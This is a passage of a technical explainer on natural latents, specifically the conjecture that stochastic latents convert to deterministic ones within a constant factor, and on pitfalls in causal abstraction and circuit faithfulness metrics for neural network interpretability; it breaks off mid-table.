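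In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen work out how large is large enough by calculating the errors of three latents that can be constructed for any distribution.

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | $I(X;Y)$ | 0 and 0 | $I(X;Y)$ |
| A copy of $X$ | 0 | 0 and $H(X\mid Y)$ | $H(X\mid Y)$ |
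| A copy of $Y$ | 0 | $H(Y\mid X)$ and 0 | $H(Y\mid X)$ |

A constant latent has error only on the mediation condition, and a copy has error only on the redundancy condition. The smallest of the three total errors, called the trivial error, is always achievable without knowing how the system works.

The trivial cost is at most half the entropy of $X$. The information that $X$ shares with $Y$ and the entropy that remains in $X$ once $Y$ is known add up to the entropy of $X$, so the smaller of the two is at most half of it. The same is true of $Y$. A theorem that allowed an error of half the entropy would therefore hold trivially for every distribution.

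A reader of Harwood and Gillen's post gave an example that reaches this limit. Let $X$ and $Y$ be strings of $2k$ bits. Their first $k$ bits are the same random bits, and the rest are independent coin flips. The strings share $k$ bits of information, and each has $k$ bits of entropy left when the other is known, so all three trivial latents have a total error of $k$ bits. But the shared half is an exact natural latent. Each string determines it, and the strings are independent given its value, so its total error is zero.

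The example also ruled out one way of proving the conjecture. Harwood and Gillen had hoped to show that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among the three trivial latents. That would have proved the conjecture, because one of the trivial latents would always have been good enough. But in the shared-bits example, the stochastic error is zero and the smallest trivial error can be arbitrarily large. A proof therefore has to show that a non-trivial latent exists.

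A nonzero error should be judged relative to the error of a constant, as adding a little noise shows. Suppose that $k=1{,}000$ and that each of the shared bits has a 1% chance of being wrong in $Y$. The first half of $X$ is still a good latent. Its total error is about 81 bits, all of it because $Y$ no longer fully determines the shared bits, while a constant would have an error of 919 bits. With $k=10$, the two errors are 0.81 and 9.2 bits. The latent is equally good in both cases, although its error is a hundred times larger in the first. For noise-free strings with $k=80$, a latent with an error of 81 bits would be slightly worse than a constant.

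### Rounding the bias of a coin

Two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin, whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, illustrate the conversion from a stochastic to a deterministic latent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the number of heads in each batch. They are independent given the exact bias, so the mediation error is zero. Once either batch is known, the other adds half a bit of information about the bias, so the total stochastic error is 1 bit.

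We can get a deterministic latent by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells and recording which cell contains the first batch's proportion of heads. The first batch determines the cell exactly, and the second usually does too, unless the proportion is close to the edge of a cell. The table gives approximate errors in bits.

| Cells | Redundancy error | Mediation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
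| 1 (a constant) | 0 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.31 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| 1,001 (a copy of $X$) | 6.09 | 0 | 6.09 |

Coarse cells leave much of the shared information unexplained, and fine cells record detail that cannot be confirmed from the second batch. The best compromise in the table is 16 cells, with a total of 1.31 bits, about 1.3 times the stochastic error and a third of the total for the trivial choice.

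With 100,000 flips per batch and 160 cells, the total is still about 1.3 bits, while the total for the trivial choice has risen to 7.2 bits. The right number of cells grows with the data, but the error from rounding doesn't. The conjecture is that this holds for every pair of observables, including ones with no obvious scale for drawing cells.

### The 2025 proof and its flaw

On 22 August 2025, after four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a latent whose three stochastic errors are each at most $\varepsilon$ can be converted into a deterministic one with errors of at most $9\varepsilon$.

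The proof first resampled the latent, replacing $\Lambda$ with a variable $\Lambda'$ drawn from the distribution of $\Lambda$ given $Y$ alone. Because $\Lambda'$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. The next step concerned the latents that keep this property and for which no error can be reduced without increasing another. Merging some of the values of such a latent makes it an exact function of the observables without increasing its errors.

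All this depended on a lemma from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which limited how much resampling could increase the error in the other redundancy condition. The lemma's proof first revealed the latent only rarely and showed a blank the rest of the time, which shrank all the errors by the same factor. The ratios between the errors stay the same, so a bound for tiny errors would hold for all errors. The proof then replaced KL divergence with a squared distance, which is a good approximation when two distributions are nearly equal. Three steps of length $\sqrt\varepsilon$ cover a distance of at most $3\sqrt\varepsilon$, and squaring this gives the bound of $9\varepsilon$.

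Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the proof before finding that the approximation was invalid. It requires the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1, but the shrinking step doesn't change that ratio. For example, shrinking might turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.0002 and 0.0001, which have a tiny difference but still a ratio of 2.

The lemma was also false. Gillen and Harwood had a counterexample in which resampling multiplied the error by more than 10, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the factor grows without limit. These examples put almost all the probability on one outcome, and some use probabilities as small as $10^{-91}$. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their numerical tests and taken them for rounding errors. Gillen suspected the same and spent a day looking for a bug.

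Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a more than 80% chance that this was a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory. Theorem 1 was not affected, because it assumes a deterministic latent and does not use resampling.

One possible repair was to measure the errors differently. In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. In this version, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so the geometric argument works without approximation. But the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, so Lorell's bound is vacuous once the original errors add up to 0.2 bits. Like total variation distance, the divergence also approaches its maximum when small discrepancies accumulate over many independent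 parts, so the repaired lemma is least useful for large systems.

The lemma's failure did not refute the conjecture, since a different construction might still produce a good deterministic latent. Harwood and Gillen therefore searched for counterexamples to the conjecture. For observables with two equally likely values, they found that the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches over observables with three values each gave a maximum ratio of about 1.79, apart from a few larger results caused by optimiser failures.

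This was decent evidence that some constant exists, but only for very small systems. For larger observables, the optimiser repeatedly got stuck on suboptimal latents. In the two-valued case, the best deterministic latent did no better than the best trivial one, so that case could not test whether a non-trivial latent appears when one is needed. In January 2026, Harwood and Gillen suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two.

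### A computer-checked constant

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture with $C=1{,}771$. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many values, and the constant is the same however many values they have. Lorell had spent about a month developing the proof with language models in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

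A computer check rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but the formal statement could still differ from the one people care about. Another researcher, who had already written a separate formal statement of the conjecture without AI, used Lorell's files to prove that version too, which is good evidence against such a mismatch.

The constant then fell quickly. Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, brought it down to 698, and by a later revision it was 96. Another contributor showed that no constant below about 1.948 can work, a bound slightly above the largest ratio Harwood and Gillen had found. The best possible constant is therefore between 1.948 and 96, and Lorell expects it to be between 2 and 5.

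The failed proof's factor of 9 applied to each error separately, so it can't be compared directly with these figures. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most $\varepsilon$, their sum is at most $3\varepsilon$, so with a constant of 96 there is a deterministic latent whose errors sum to at most $288\varepsilon$.

The proof has given people less insight than proofs usually do. Lorell considers it too ugly to write out in prose, and it does not give a practical way to construct $\Gamma$. One researcher working on the problem expects the proof of a nearly tight bound to give much more insight, because the proof of a loose bound can rely on steps that have little to do with why the result is true.

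### Why the theorem bounds the sum of the errors

The theorem bounds only a sum of the errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the original and smaller redundancy errors, or the reverse. A stronger version would require $\Gamma$ to mediate at least as well as $\Lambda$ and bound its redundancy errors by a multiple of the original ones. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, disproved this version with a counterexample that uses two bits.

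Let $X$ be a fair coin flip and $Y$ a noisy copy that differs from $X$ with probability $q<\tfrac12$. Write $h(q)$ for the entropy of a coin with bias $q$. The stochastic latent shows the value of $X$ with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is $(1-\lambda)I(X;Y)$, because conditioning on it removes the shared information only when it isn't blank. Its redundancy errors add up to $\lambda h(q)$.

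A deterministic latent has no such intermediate option. A constant has a mediation error of $I(X;Y)$, which is too large for any $\lambda$ above zero. The four possible pairs of values of the two bits can be arranged in a ring so that neighbours share either their value of $X$ or their value of $Y$. If a function gives different answers for two neighbours, the value they share does not determine the function's answer, which adds $h(q)/2$ to the redundancy errors. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, so its total error is at least $h(q)$, which is exactly the total error of a copy of $X$.

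The deterministic redundancy error is therefore $1/\lambda$ times the stochastic one, whatever the value of $q$. If the latent shows $X$ only 1% of the time, the ratio is 100. The ratio grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so no constant can bound it, even though the system never has more than two bits.

The counterexample works only if the requirement is exact. With a small allowance $\eta$ for extra mediation error, a constant latent is acceptable once $\lambda I(X;Y)\le\eta$, and the ratio cannot exceed $I(X;Y)/\eta$. The example poses no problem for the original conjecture, because when $\lambda$ is small, the stochastic latent is almost always blank and its total error is close to $I(X;Y)$, so a constant latent is almost as good. Researchers are still looking for a true statement that controls the errors separately.

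### More than two observables

Another computer-checked proof, made largely with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extends the result to any number of observables, but its bound depends on that number. The proof covers latents that can be recovered from any single observable, latents that can be recovered when only one observable is missing, and the cases in between.

Dividing the observables into two groups and treating each group as one observable avoids this dependence. The two-observable theorem then applies with a constant of 96, however large the groups are. This has the same disadvantages as grouping the rolls of a die.

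### When a constant of 96 is informative

The theorem is useful only when 96 times the stochastic error is less than the trivial cost, because otherwise one of the three trivial latents already meets the guaranteed bound. The table shows how demanding this condition is for the noisy strings. It takes the first half of $X$ as the stochastic latent and gives, for each constant, the highest noise rate at which the bound is below the trivial cost.

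| Constant | Largest informative stochastic error, as a share of the trivial cost | Highest noise rate in the shared bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | 0.06% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 698 | 0.14% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 96 | 1.04% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 16 |

These thresholds don't depend on the length of the strings, because the guaranteed bound and the error of a constant latent both grow in proportion to the length. For a noise rate of 1% and $k=1{,}000$, the theorem guarantees a latent with an error of at most 7,757 bits, but a constant latent has an error of only 919 bits. If the theorem's constant factor were 2, the bound would be 162 bits, and it would be informative at any length.

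More data helps with the coin, but extremely slowly. The total stochastic error of the bias stays at about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 96 bits. The trivial error increases by only half a bit each time the number of flips doubles, so it would take more than $10^{58}$ flips per batch to reach 96 bits. With a constant of 2, about 75 flips would be enough.

The constant also affects any later result that uses the deterministic latent. Suppose Alice has a stochastic latent with a total error of $s$ and uses the theorem to replace it with $\Gamma$. By the argument behind Theorem 1, Bob's latent then determines $\Gamma$ to within Bob's own mediation error plus up to $96s$. If Bob's latent mediates perfectly and Alice wants to guarantee an error of at most 1 bit, $s$ must be about 0.01 bits or less. Even then, the guarantee is vacuous if $\Gamma$ has less than 1 bit of entropy.

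For a particular system, constructing a deterministic latent and measuring its errors is usually better. For the coin, sixteen cells gave a total error of 1.31 bits, far below the theorem's bound of 96 bits. The theorem matters more for general arguments, where there is no specific latent to measure. It rules out any family of systems, whatever their size, in which the stochastic error shrinks towards zero while every deterministic latent remains poor.

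## Causal abstraction: approximate matches between networks and algorithms

Causal abstraction compares a neural network with a simple algorithm that might explain how the network computes its answers. A researcher intervenes on a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and checks whether the two still give the same answer. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every intervention, so researchers usually report an approximate match. A good score can come from the choice of tests, or from the function that translates between network and algorithm, even if the network does nothing like what the algorithm describes.

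### One interchange intervention

A standard test case is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "yes" if the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the left pair is equal, $L$, and whether the right pair is equal, $R$, then checks whether $L$ and $R$ have the same truth value. Another computes only $L$ as a separate step and does the rest at once. Both give the correct answer on every input, so we can't tell from a network's ordinary answers which of them it uses, if either.

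An interchange intervention can tell them apart. The researcher runs the algorithm on two inputs, a base and a source, then repeats the base run with one variable set to its value from the source run. In this example the four items are bits.

| Run | Input | $L$ | $R$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | true | false | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | false | true | no |
| Base, with $L$ from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | false | false | yes |

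The same swap now has to work inside a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small hand-built network for this task, and the following is adapted from it. The first layer has four neurons, with activations

$$\max(0,x_1-x_2),\quad \max(0,x_2-x_1),\quad \max(0,x_3-x_4),\quad \max(0,x_4-x_3).$$

Let $a$ be the sum of the first two activations and $b$ the sum of the last two. The later layers compute $\max(0,\,|a-b|-0.99(a+b))$, and the answer is "yes" if the result is zero. The base input gives activations of (0, 0, 1, 0) and a result of 0.01, so the answer is "no". The source input gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and the answer is again "no". Copying the first two activations from the source run into the base run gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Both $a$ and $b$ are then 1, so the result is zero and the answer is "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

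In this network, the first two neurons represent $L$ and the last two represent $R$. Every possible swap works, so the match is exact. Trained networks seldom represent each variable in separate neurons, so researchers usually add an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which represent $L$ and others $R$. They swap the coordinates that represent $L$, then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to ordinary activations.

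In 2024, Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others introduced distributed alignment search, which trains the alignment map $\phi$ while keeping the network's weights fixed. Training adjusts $\phi$ until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts, so this fits the map to the same kind of test that researchers later use to judge it.

### Worst-case and average errors

In 2019, Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern defined approximate causal abstraction by its worst case. The error is the largest distance, over all permitted interventions, between the state that the simple model predicts and the state that the detailed system actually reaches:

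$$e=\max_i\; d\big(\tau(\text{network under } i),\ \text{algorithm under } \omega(i)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates the interventions. Interpretability researchers more often report an average, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). This is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

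The number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the number of variables in the algorithm. An intervention can leave a yes-or-no variable alone, set it to true or set it to false, so $n$ variables allow $3^n$ interventions. That is 9 interventions for two variables and about 3.5 billion for 20. Testing 10,000 of those 3.5 billion would cover fewer than three in a million.

Adding interventions can never lower a worst-case error. If the distance only records whether the answers differ, a single failure among 3.5 billion interventions gives an error of 1, the same as failing on all of them. A low worst-case error is therefore a very strong result, but sampling cannot establish it. A high worst-case error reveals almost nothing about how often the algorithm is wrong.

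The IIA depends on which swaps the researcher tests. Suppose an algorithm has 20 yes-or-no variables, and its answer flips whenever any one of them flips. A network represents 19 of them perfectly, but swapping the last one has no effect. If each test swaps one variable at random, one test in 20 swaps the missing variable, and in half of those tests the source and the base have the same value, so the swap shouldn't change the answer. The IIA is then 97.5%, and with 200 variables it would be 99.75%. If each variable instead has a 50% chance of being part of any given swap, the same defect lowers the IIA to 75%.

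A score also needs a baseline. When a task has two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of 50%, so a score of 80% is only 60% of the way from chance to a perfect match. Another useful baseline is a network that answers correctly but does not respond to swaps. On the hierarchical equality task, this network also scores 50%, because half of the swaps leave the correct answer unchanged.

For other algorithms this second baseline can be far higher. Suppose an algorithm answers "yes" only if ten conditions all hold, each with a probability of one half. Swapping one condition changes the answer only if the other nine hold and the source differs from the base, which happens about once in 1,024 tests. A network that does not respond to swaps would therefore have an IIA of 99.9%. With two conditions it would have 75%, so adding conditions raises the trivial solution's score. Reporting a separate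 score for the swaps that should change the answer exposes the problem, because the unresponsive network gets 0% on those.

Errors also build up when researchers stack abstractions, for example by simplifying a network to a circuit of a few dozen components and then simplifying the circuit to a three-step algorithm. In 2021, Eigil Rischel and Sebastian Weichwald argued that the total error should never exceed the sum of the errors of the individual abstractions, and they constructed a measure with this property. But this bound grows with each added abstraction. If the error cannot exceed 1 anyway, ten abstractions with errors of 0.1 each give a bound of 1, which is vacuous.

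Averages don't guarantee even this. Suppose a circuit matches a network on 95% of one set of swaps, and an algorithm matches the circuit on 95% of a second set. The algorithm need not match the network on 90% of either set, because the second set might contain mostly swaps on which the circuit fails.

### Why any algorithm can match any network

All these problems would remain even if the alignment map were trustworthy, but an unrestricted map can also guarantee a perfect score by itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers all interchange interventions, including those that swap in values from runs that already contained a swap.

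| Assumption | When it holds | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | Text and digital images | None |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Almost surely for untrained transformers, if arithmetic is exact | Wider layers have more room to keep inputs apart |
| From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Usually, although narrow layers can make some words impossible to output | Easier to meet |
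| Each variable of the algorithm can have its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | When the network is wide and deep enough | Easier to meet |
| The network solves the task | Depends on the task | Usually easier to meet |

Larger networks generally meet four of the five assumptions more easily, so the unrestricted definition is most likely to be vacuous for the large models that people most want to explain.

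The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. There are countably many inputs and countably many swaps, so only countably many activation vectors can arise in a layer. Because the real numbers are uncountable, one can choose new coordinates so that each coordinate alone identifies the entire activation vector. A coordinate assigned to $L$ then contains the value of $L$, along with everything else about the input.

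The second step deals with the swaps. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and two inputs produce activation vectors that the map sends to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Replacing the first run's first coordinate with the second run's gives (2, 1), which no ordinary run produces. If the algorithm answers "yes" for this swap, the inverse map can send (2, 1) to any unused activation vector from which the rest of the network also answers "yes".

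Such a vector always exists. By the third assumption, at least one vector leads to "yes", and because the network is continuous, all nearby vectors do too. There are uncountably many of these nearby vectors and only countably many swaps, so every swap can have its own vector and the map stays invertible.

The resulting map is a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. The network only has to give different inputs different activations and have some activations that lead to each answer. The proof therefore works for any algorithm, including one unrelated to how the network reaches its answers.

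### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem assumes unlimited precision and places no limit on how complicated the map can be, so it doesn't show that training would find such a map. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it would, using three kinds of alignment map. The first was the identity, which leaves the neurons as they are, and here they searched for the best neurons to swap. The second was an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the space of activations but not stretch it. The third was a reversible network, a non-linear network with an exact inverse, which can be made more powerful by adding layers or widening them.

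The first network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. The apparent location of the variables in this network depended on the map. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for the algorithm that computes $L$ and $R$ was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which would suggest that the network stores the two equalities early and has combined them by the third layer. When the map was a reversible network of ten layers, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers.

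The most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. An untrained network has not learned to compare anything, so most of this score must come from the map. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

One algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step, did not fit. Its IIA stayed at about 50%, or chance level, whichever map Sutter and colleagues used, which seems to conflict with the theorem. They found no two inputs with the same activations among 1.28 million samples, so the network had not discarded the first item. A reversible network fitted to only 1,000 swaps reached over 99% on those swaps, but with the usual 1.28 million it could not exceed 55% even on its training data.

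The likely explanation is that the reversible network was too small. In the third layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same truth values for $L$ and $R$ was about 45 times closer together than the closest pair with different truth values, compared with only about two times at the input. The trained network had brought inputs that differ only in details irrelevant to the task close together, and the map would have had to separate them again. A given map architecture may therefore be unable to produce a perfect map even when one exists.

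The second set of experiments used smaller language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. For example, after "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm's only variable recorded the order of the two names.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet an eight-layer reversible network achieved near-perfect IIA on untrained models of every size, so IIA was a poor measure of what the models had learned. IIA was also near-perfect throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, which began to do the task well only after about 3,000 steps. The two smallest models scored lower when fully trained than when untrained, possibly because their activations bunch together late in training, which makes the information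 harder for the reversible network to extract.

### Testing whether a map generalises

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. A lookup table normally would not work on new inputs. One experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they trained the alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low. If the map had captured a variable for the order of the names, changing the names should not have mattered.

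However, the high scores on untrained models also came from swaps that were not used to train the map. The map still succeeded because those swaps used the same names or the same kind of random vectors as the training data. An ordinary held-out test is therefore not enough, and the test data has to differ from the training data in ways that should be irrelevant if the proposed explanation is correct.

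Philosophers have faced a version of this problem for decades in asking what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to implement a computation. In early answers, it was enough for some mapping to exist from physical states to computational states. Triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that this was too weak. David Chalmers proposed that the system must also break down into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues make this idea precise with causal abstraction, but they still have to say which mappings should count.

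One of their examples shows how much a change of variables can alter the description of a circuit. The circuit computes $L$ but never uses it, and separately computes the final answer, $D$, from all four inputs in one step. Suppose we define a new variable that is true when $L$ and $D$ have the same truth value. This variable always equals $R$, because $D$ is true exactly when $L$ and $R$ match. Described with the new variable, the circuit computes $L$ and $R$ and compares them.

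The match is exact, even under interventions, if the interventions are also redefined. Changing $L$ while holding $R$ fixed in the new description means changing both $L$ and $D$ in the old one. So a circuit in which $L$ has no effect on the answer becomes one in which $L$ helps determine it. Someone who accepts every invertible change of variables has to accept both descriptions. Geiger and colleagues warn that lax rules for mappings may allow too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides for choosing the rules.

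### How much a linear map can fit

Researchers usually allow only linear maps. This makes sense if networks store concepts as directions in activation space, as many believe they often do. The proof of the general theorem doesn't work for linear maps, because they can't act as arbitrary lookup tables. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the IIA of linear maps also rose roughly in step with the model's performance, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also supply part of the solution.

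A result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives an idea of how strong the restriction is. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position, and give each one of two labels. A flat boundary through the origin can separate the two groups for

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of the $2^N$ possible labellings. When $N$ is at most $d$, this is all of them. When $N=2d$, it is exactly half, and beyond that the share quickly falls towards zero. In a layer with 16 neurons, a linear classifier can fit every labelling of 16 points and half the labellings of 32 points, but fewer than one in a trillion of the labellings of 100 points.

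Language model layers are much wider. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model they have 2,048 dimensions, so a linear classifier could fit any labelling of 2,000 sentences, even one based on coin flips. Probes are classifiers trained on a network's activations, and the dispute over how complex they should be concerns the same problem.

An alignment map has to do more than classify. If a linear map assigns one coordinate to a variable, swapping that coordinate changes the base activations $h_b$ to

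$$h'=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w,\qquad r\cdot w=1,$$

where $h_s$ is the source's activation vector. The map reads the variable's value along the direction $r$ and writes the new value along $w$. An orthogonal map has to use the same direction for both, but a general linear map can use different ones.

Cover's result also applies to the reading step. If there are at most $d$ inputs and their activation vectors are linearly independent, some $r$ gives a reading of exactly +1 for every input with one label and −1 for every input with the other, whatever the labels mean. A swap between inputs with the same label then changes nothing, and a swap between inputs with different labels moves the activations by $\pm 2w$. If the network has a direction that controls its answer, $w$ can be chosen to move the activations along it, and the swaps will then make a meaningless label appear to control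 the answer.

The writing step has no counterpart in Cover's result. It requires a direction that already controls the answer, and a linear map can't create one in the network. Orthogonal maps are also more restricted, because they can't amplify a small difference in the readings into a large change in the activations. A linear map's success on its training data is weak evidence unless there are many more distinct inputs than dimensions, so wider networks need more inputs. Success on held-out inputs is much better evidence, because a map that has fitted arbitrary labels will fail on them.

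### Parasite features

Even success on held-out inputs can mislead when the label is a real feature that the network doesn't use for the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) opens with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" leads to "is" and "the keys" to "are". A neuron is added that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no connections to later layers. The new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender has no effect on the verb.

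An alignment map can still combine the idle gender neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", which makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. It reads one direction that separates the inputs and writes along an unrelated direction that steers the output.

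They prove that a linear map can always create a parasite feature if such directions exist and the inputs are separated well enough. Suppose the map multiplies each difference in readings by a factor $k$ before writing it along the steering direction. Three quantities decide whether some $k$ works:

- the margin, which is how far each label's readings are from zero, so that swapping between labels changes the reading by more than twice the margin;
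- the spread, which is the largest difference in readings between two inputs with the same label;
- the gap, which is the smallest distance from any input's activations to a point where the answer might change.

A swap between labels has to carry the activations past the far threshold from wherever they start. If $m$ is the greatest distance that this might require, $k$ must be at least $m/(2\times\text{margin})$. A swap within a label must not change the answer, so $k$ must be less than the gap divided by the spread. A suitable $k$ exists whenever

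$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}}>\frac{m}{2\times\text{margin}}.$$

With no more inputs than dimensions, a linear map can usually reduce the spread to zero, by the argument from Cover's result, and the condition then holds for any labels. With more inputs, whether it holds depends on how tightly the network clusters them. An orthogonal map leaves no choice of $k$, so the theorem for orthogonal maps has stricter conditions. The margin itself must exceed $m$, and the spread must be small along both directions. Restricting maps to rotations therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

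The experiments used a class of maps only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a general linear map to two coordinates. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, these maps made gender control the number of the verb on held-out sentences more strongly than rotations did. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, a swap using one of these maps made the required verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a swap using a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both kinds of map. The rotations may also have found parasite features, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave this open.

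Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls the number of English verbs, so this case is harmless. Their second case, how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. The model adds these numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that it might use a carry variable, which is true when the units digits add up to more than 9. If it does, copying the variable's value from 18 + 11 (no carry) into 27 + 64 (carry) should change the answer from 91 to 81.

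Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly larger class of maps found one that worked on held-out sums. Several checks suggest that it was a parasite feature. The same class of maps could also make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Because the maps succeed just as well for variables that no sensible method of addition would use, such as a carry that adds 7, their success for the plausible variable is weak evidence that the network uses it.

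Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needs them for addition. This is weaker evidence, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The direction that separated the sums was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, which fits the diagnosis. For the agreement of verbs with singular or plural subjects, the same analysis found that the two directions could be aligned. Llama may still have a carry variable, stored in a non-linear form or in dimensions that the search did not find.

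A further experiment tested whether new vocabulary would reveal a parasite feature. The model read short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the map had to make the topic, food or entertainment, control the predicted sentiment. The training and test reviews used entirely different nouns and adjectives. On the test reviews, swapping the topic still made the target sentiment 37 times as likely relative to the other one. The map therefore worked on new words, whereas the non-linear maps for indirect object identification had failed on new names. The parasite feature generalizes because the model does represent whether a review is about food, and this representation extends to new words.

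Generalisation is therefore a necessary test but not a sufficient one. It rejects maps that have memorised their training data, but it can't reject a map that connects two genuine features that the network keeps separate. A more direct check is to try to align deliberately false algorithms with the network, using the same class of maps. A plausible algorithm should score clearly higher than the false ones. Even that would not single out one explanation, since several circuits can sometimes explain the same network equally well.

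### Restricting which variables a map can mix

A map restricted to be linear can still mix any neuron with any other. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this mixing in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. They start with a representation whose coordinates are already grouped into blocks, one for each concept, and ask which invertible changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve every abstraction that uses those blocks.

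Any invertible change within each block, linear or not, followed by a rearrangement of the coordinates, preserves every abstraction. The record of which coordinates belong to which concept must change to match. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction, although it may preserve a particular one.

A two-bit example shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. Each bit represents one concept. If we replace the first bit with one that is 1 when the original bits differ and 0 when they match, and keep the second as it is, the first concept depends on both new bits and no longer has a block of its own. Setting that concept to 0 used to mean setting the first bit to 0. Now it means copying the second bit into the first, so the intervention no longer sets a bit to a fixed value.

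This result and the linear restriction permit different maps. Non-linear changes within a block are harmless, but a linear map that combines two blocks may not be. The map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is outside the permitted class because each of its coordinates contains information about the whole layer. The map that links gender and number is also outside the class if the two have separate blocks.

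However, the theorem assumes that someone has already found the right blocks. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between independently trained networks and approximately preserved their effects. In a language model, finding the blocks is most of the problem, and a search that relied only on IIA could select a parasite feature as a block.

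## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers often begin with a simpler claim, that a small part of the network, called a circuit, accounts for most of its performance on some task. In a language model, a circuit is usually a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. It can also be a set of connections between these components, called edges. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance remains. This test doesn't require an alignment map, but its result depends heavily on the ablation method, and many different circuits can pass it.

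### The normalised recovery score

Performance on a task with one right and one wrong answer is usually measured by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one. At zero, the model finds the two equally likely. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

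$$\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 100% if it matches the full model and 0% if it does no better than the fully ablated one. Scores can also be negative or above 100%. The trivial solution is the whole network, which always scores 100%, so a score means little without the size of the circuit.

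The faithfulness score measures how much of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full model the circuit recovers, so a worse ablated baseline raises the score. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 3, the score is 75% when the ablated model has a logit difference of 0, and 87.5% when it has −4.

| Logit difference of the fully ablated model | Score of the circuit |
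|---|---|
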